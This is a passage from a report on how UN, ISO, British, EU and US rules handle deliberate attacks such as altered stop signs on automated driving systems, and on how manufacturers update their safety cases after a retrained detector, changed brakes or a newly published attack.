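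A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both sets of UN rules as relying more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single performance metric. A safety argument can cover an adversary who adapts, but two authorities may judge the same argument differently. *Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (Skoglund, Thorsén and colleagues, 2025) found that the UN assessment method behind these rules gives little practical guidance on structuring an argument or setting acceptance criteria. A guidance document that covers the structure of safety cases is due to go before the UN forum in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the drafters expect to propose further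 amendments to the rules by January 2029.

AUTOCRYPT describes the new rules' treatment of attacks as consistent with Regulation 155. If authorities leave attacks entirely to that regulation, its narrow definition will apply to the new rules too. A proposal on incident reporting in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* is similarly narrow, because it refers to threats to safety-relevant electronic control units, the car's onboard computers. AUTOCRYPT also reports that an ADS must prevent "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. Researchers have published attacks on stop signs for years, so a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable.

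### Standards for security, safety and AI

Manufacturers also use standards to build their arguments. The table covers the editions of the years shown.

| Standard | What it mainly requires | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), cybersecurity engineering | A process, plus an argument in the form of a cybersecurity case | Its main subject, for electrical and electronic systems |
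| ISO 21448 (2022), safety of the intended functionality | A process for finding hazards that arise without a malfunction, with test targets that the manufacturer sets | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025), safety of automated driving systems | Guidance on a process for design, verification and validation | Outlines cybersecurity where it affects safety |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), safety and artificial intelligence | A process and an argument for AI components | Mainly concerns errors and insufficient performance, not attackers |
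| UL 4600 (2023), evaluation of autonomous products | An argument, in the form of a safety case that an independent assessor checks | The safety case must consider security, but the methods come from elsewhere |

None of these standards sets a maximum success rate for attacks. A manufacturer could also leave altered signs out of the ISO 21448 analysis because they are a security matter, and then rate the attack as hardly feasible under ISO/SAE 21434 because the attacker has to reach the sign in person. Each decision would be defensible on its own, but together they would leave nobody responsible for testing the system against altered signs.

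### Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed in the UN discussions that manufacturers explain how they apply a similar benchmark. Manufacturers could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly.

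This benchmark covers the altered stop sign quite well when applied to each situation, because a human driver can still read the sign and a car that runs it falls short. It covers almost no adversarial conditions if it is applied to average crash rates. Streetsblog USA reports that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. If nobody attacked the cars during that time, the figure is no evidence of how they would respond to an attack.

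In the EU, new cars must comply with UN Regulation 155, and fully automated vehicles also need approval under a European Commission regulation. The current consolidated version of the Commission's regulation dates from March 2026. It is debatable whether that regulation covers a sabotaged road sign.

The US is moving towards assessing automated vehicles by measured results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wants to define "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends. NHTSA scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026, so no federal performance standard exists yet.

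In July 2026, NHTSA announced ASCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A month earlier, it had withdrawn its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. NHTSA is also updating its guidance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and post-crash procedures as the main topics, but not attacks.

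Objective tests would make approvals easier to compare, but they would share the weakness of any fixed test set. Some could also make cars easier for an adversary to exploit. Streetsblog USA wants the standards to include exceptional situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through against the signal. If cars score better for obeying such gestures, NHTSA should add a test in which an impostor makes them.

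### After an update or a new attack

A well-organised case shows which evidence a change affects. If the manufacturer retrains the sign detector, the proof of the stopping claim remains valid. But the search, the random runs and the track tests were all done with the old detector, so the manufacturer has to repeat them and recheck how often the two detectors disagree on ordinary signs.

A change to the brakes has different consequences. Suppose new measurements show that the car decelerates at only 4.5 m/s² instead of 5. It then needs 29.5 m to stop, so the recognition claim must change from 27 m to 29.5 m. If the testers recorded the recognition distance in every run, they can compare the old results with the new limit without repeating the runs. A run in which the car recognised the sign at 28 m, for example, would now fail. The search may still need to continue, because it may not have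 fully covered alterations close to those that seemed safe under the old limit.

Changes outside the vehicle can matter as much as changes to it. Skoglund and colleagues assessed a truck that reverses into a loading dock at 3 km/h, on a type of site that usually has fences and gate control. If the operator opens the gate to the public, more people can interfere with the truck, and the threat model is out of date even though the truck is the same.

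When someone publishes a new attack, the manufacturer should first check whether the threat model allows it. If it does and the attack works, the recognition claim is false. The earlier search also missed the attack, which weakens any other claim that relies on the same search method. If the threat model excludes the attack, the recognition claim may still be true, but the side claim about the threat is in doubt. The bound from 150 random runs doesn't change in either case, because the attack doesn't affect ordinary dirt.

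Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessment current, to check whether their security measures still work against new threats, and to respond "within a reasonable timeframe". Their monitoring must include vehicles already on the road. The companion UN Regulation 156 covers how manufacturers manage software updates, including whether an update affects an approved system. A quick update gives an adversary less time, but new evidence takes longer to produce. In the PARAPET study, the search alone took more than ten days.

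Restricting how the car drives can make up for that gap. If a new alteration delays recognition until 15 m before the line, a car at 15 m/s can't stop in time, but one at 10 m/s needs only 13 m. The manufacturer could limit the speed near every stop sign on the map until it has tested a better detector. This measure depends on the map being complete and the car's position estimate being correct, so the manufacturer has to add both assumptions to the safety case.

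Skoglund and colleagues also propose using the performance indicators from the safety case to monitor vehicles in service. For example, cars could report the distance at which they recognised each stop sign. A sudden drop in that distance at a single junction would suggest that someone has altered the sign or that a branch has grown in front of it. If no car recognises a sign, there is no distance to report, so the manufacturer would also have to compare the reports with the map.
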